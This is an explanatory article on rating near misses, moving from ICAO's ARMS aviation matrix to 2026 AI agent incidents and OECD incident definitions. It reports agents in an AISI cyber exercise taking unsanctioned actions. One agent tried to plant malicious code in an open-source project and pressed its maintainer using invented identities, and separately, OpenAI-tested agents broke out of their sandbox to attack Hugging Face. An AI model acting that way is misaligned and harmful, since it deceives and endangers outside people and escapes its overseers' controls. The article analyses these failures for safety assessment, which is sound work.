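The name causes few problems on a reporting form. A pilot can answer one question quickly, and the wording discourages pilots from answering that nothing happened. But an event that could have killed one person gets the same level as one that could have killed 200. Someone may also copy "Low" into a risk matrix as the severity, then lower the likelihood because of the same barriers.

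### The two questions in ARMS

Airlines can use a method that keeps the harm and the barriers apart. ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024) describes how assessors answer two questions about an event:

1. If it had turned into an accident, what would the most credible outcome have been?
2. How effective were the remaining barriers between the event and that accident?

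The answers lead to a box in a four-by-four matrix, where the values rise steeply from 1 to 2,500. Airlines can set their own values, and the ones below are an example.

| Most credible outcome | Strong barriers | Limited barriers | Weak barriers | No effective barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic accident | 50 | 100 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Major accident | 10 | 20 | 100 | 500 |
| Minor injury or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
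| No accident | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Assessors don't have to estimate how often the event occurs, because it has already occurred. ICAO considers the ratings much less subjective for that reason, although people can still disagree about the barriers. In the earlier notation, the value combines *q* with *H0*, the harm if the protection fails, and leaves out *f*, the event's frequency.

Suppose a controller forgets that a maintenance van is on the runway and clears an airliner with 150 people on board to land. The airport has no runway alarm. At the last moment the captain sees the van's lights and climbs away. The table shows the ratings for this near miss under both methods, with two others for comparison.

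| Near miss | Ministry of Defence level | ARMS answers | Example value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The captain sees the van at the last moment | High | Catastrophic, weak barriers | 500 |
| An alarm alerts the controller a minute before landing, and the captain is watching too | Low | Catastrophic, strong barriers | 50 |
| A loose trailer rolls towards an empty aircraft in a deserted, fenced area and happens to stop | Negligible | Minor damage, no effective barrier | 100 |

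Both methods rank the first event as the most serious, but they rank the other two in opposite orders. The Ministry of Defence scale covers only death and injury, so the trailer comes last. ARMS also counts damage, and only luck protected the aircraft, so the trailer comes second.

An ARMS score of 500 can mean a catastrophic accident with only weak barriers left to prevent it, or a major accident with no effective barrier. The method is useful because it separates severity from barrier effectiveness. An airline that keeps only the score loses that separation, so it should also record the answers on severity and barriers.

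As with the fall and the safety net, the wording of the event can affect its severity rating. The assessor should write "the controller cleared an aircraft to land on an occupied runway", because "the aircraft climbed away after the captain saw the van" seems to leave no danger to rate.

Airlines can add up the values of many events to monitor risk over time. With the example values, ten landings saved by the runway alarm count as much as one saved by the captain's last-minute glance. That seems reasonable, because a controller who keeps forgetting vans is a problem even when the alarm keeps working. But the total will also rise if staff report more events, so a higher total may be a good sign.

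ICAO lists several limits of the method. It covers only events that have happened, and each value applies to one event, not to all similar ones. It assumes a simple chain of causes, and an organisation has to build a model of its own barriers before using it. Nobody has reviewed the method since 2010, and the working group that created it no longer meets.

### The malicious code that a maintainer refused

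In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running AI agents through a cybersecurity exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published that August, describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations on the internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

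In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), a university student with no connection to the test had warned the maintainer. The student briefly doubted his conclusion when the agent's accounts argued with him, then checked the code again and confirmed it was malicious.

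AISI found no resulting harm, so the actual severity is nil or close to it. To work out the potential severity, an assessor can list the barriers.

| Barrier | What happened |
|---|---|
| The developers' filters against cyber misuse | AISI had switched them off to measure the models' full ability |
| Limits on internet access | AISI had deliberately allowed open access |
| Monitoring | General security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, up to three days after the actions began |
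| Isolation from AISI's other systems | No agent tried to break through it |
| Review by the maintainer | The maintainer refused the code after the student's warning |

In the fourth row's incident, the isolation didn't fail, but no agent tested it, so the incident provides no evidence that it would hold. The monitoring helped because AISI stopped every run within about an hour of the alert, but the agent had already submitted the malicious code by then.

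Both rating methods come from aviation and need some adaptation. Read literally, the Ministry of Defence scale might give Negligible, since it is hard to see how code in this project would have killed anyone. If the assessor replaces death and injury with "malicious code runs on users' computers", the scale suggests Medium, because the maintainer's review was a barrier that could be missed. But reporters make no allowance for luck, and from AISI's point of view the student's help was luck. Another maintainer might have faced the same pressure without a warning, so High seems the better rating.

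Under ARMS, the most credible outcome is that the code would have reached people who installed this project. If the assessor treats that outcome as equivalent to a major accident and the barriers as weak, the example value is 100. The agent could have done far more damage through software that thousands of companies rely on, but that would be a different event, and it belongs in AISI's next hazard analysis.

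AISI similarly found that in several cases the safety margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. It treated the event as a serious incident although it caused no harm.

AISI can't give the maintainer any credit in its next assessment, because nobody had warned the maintainer that a test agent might turn up and no procedure ensured that a careful stranger would be reading the discussion. A plant operator with so little preparation would get no credit either.

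### The Hugging Face breach

Earlier the same month, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to SC Media, those agents exploited weaknesses in their *sandbox*, the isolated environment meant to contain them, whereas AISI's agents used internet access that they had been given.

The difference affects which rating needs to change. An analyst may have lowered the severity rating because isolation limits what an agent can reach. Once agents have broken out, the analyst can no longer defend that reduction, and the rating should return to what it would be without the sandbox until someone shows that the repaired version holds. In the AISI case, the analyst had no such reason to lower the severity, because AISI had left the internet open.

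Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, suggests treating these two events and a similar disclosure by Anthropic as three distinct kinds of failure, each with its own remedy, rather than as steps of rising severity. That is good advice for deciding what to repair, because the changes AISI is introducing, finer control over internet access along with monitoring that can block actions as they happen, would not fix a faulty sandbox elsewhere. But an organisation with limited money also has to decide which repair to make first, and for that it needs to estimate how bad each failure could have been.

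### How the OECD separates harm from near misses

Organisations that collect reports about AI don't agree on whether a caught failure is an "incident". The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, separates actual from potential harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, propose five terms:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AI incident | An event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm to health, property, communities or the environment, disrupts critical infrastructure, or violates rights |
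| Serious AI incident | An incident with, for example, a death or a serious violation of human rights |
| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope |
| AI hazard | An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident |
| Serious AI hazard | An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster |

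Near misses count as AI hazards, so the refused code is a hazard, given AISI's finding of no harm. The Hugging Face breach is probably an incident, because breaking into a company's systems arguably harms its property.

Other sources use "incident" differently. The AI Incident Database's *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)* page lists the AISI case as an incident, although the page records no identified harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses the term for both harm and near misses, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. Two organisations could therefore publish very different counts of AI incidents from the same events.

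The OECD has good reason to separate harm that occurred from harm that "could plausibly" have occurred. People who have suffered harm may need compensation or treatment. Actual harm is also usually easier to establish, because one can imagine a way for almost any software fault to lead to something terrible.

The term "AI hazard" is too broad. It covers both risks in a system's design or training that have never caused trouble and events that someone stopped at the last moment. An analyst who wants to know how often a system fails needs to count the stopped events separately.

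The reporting form in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) has 29 items. Severity is one of the seven mandatory items, and its options are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster and other. Anyone who reads these options as a scale would rank an overdose that could have killed a patient but was caught (a serious hazard) below a mild rash caused by a wrong prescription (an incident).

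Reporters can partly solve this problem by selecting more than one option. If an AI system gave one patient a rash and could easily have killed another, they could report both an incident and a serious hazard. But the form doesn't require them to say what stopped the harm. The fields for preventive action and the system's degree of autonomy are optional.

### What disappears when caught failures count as harmless

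Most obviously, recording only actual harm understates how often a system fails. If pharmacists catch nine in ten of an AI system's dangerous recommendations, a hospital that records only harm to patients counts just a tenth of them.

It can also miss a change in the system. If a new version makes five times as many dangerous recommendations, but the pharmacists become more alert and catch 98% of them instead of 90%, the same number get past the pharmacists as before.

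| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous recommendations a year | 100 | 500 |
| Share that pharmacists catch | 90% | 98% |
| Recommendations that reach patients | 10 | 10 |

The hospital recorded the same harm in both years, but the AI system now makes five times as many dangerous recommendations, and patients depend much more on the pharmacists to catch them. If the catch rate fell back to 90%, 50 dangerous recommendations would reach patients instead of ten.

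A rating of "harmless" can also end the inquiry. ICAO mentions that these ratings help people decide whether to investigate. An organisation that rated only the harm done would have had little reason to examine the refused code. AISI's investigation found faults that had nothing to do with the maintainer. In some runs, for example, staff had given the agents the wrong instructions, which made the task seem impossible without going outside its intended scope.

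Rating every near miss as if the worst had happened would also lose information, because the rating wouldn't distinguish a failure stopped by several good controls from one stopped by luck. A useful record includes the harm done, the most credible harm, what prevented it, and whether that protection was planned.

### When to reopen the original rating

An incident should send the analyst back to the rating made before the event if any of these is true:

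- The harm, or the most credible harm, was worse than the recorded severity.
- A control that the rating relied on failed, or turned out to be missing.
- Something outside the record prevented the harm, such as a passing student.
- The failure is happening more often than the analyst estimated.
- The system, its users or its surroundings have changed in a way that could affect the rating.

For the fourth condition, the analyst should compare near misses with the estimate before controls, because a caught overdose still shows that the system made the mistake. In the earlier hospital example, that estimate was 1 in 200 a year. If the pharmacist caught two such overdoses in the first year, the estimate would almost certainly be wrong, because at that rate two overdoses would happen in the same year only about once in 80,000 years.

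If a system makes about as many mistakes as expected and its reviewers catch about the expected share, the analyst can log a caught mistake without changing the rating. In principle, the rating can also stay the same after a harmful event that falls within the estimated likelihood, although the organisation should still investigate to find out which control failed.

The last condition can apply before any incident occurs. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. It now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. An organisation that uses AI agents could go further and reconsider the rating whenever it adopts a new model, since a control that contained the old model may not contain the new one.
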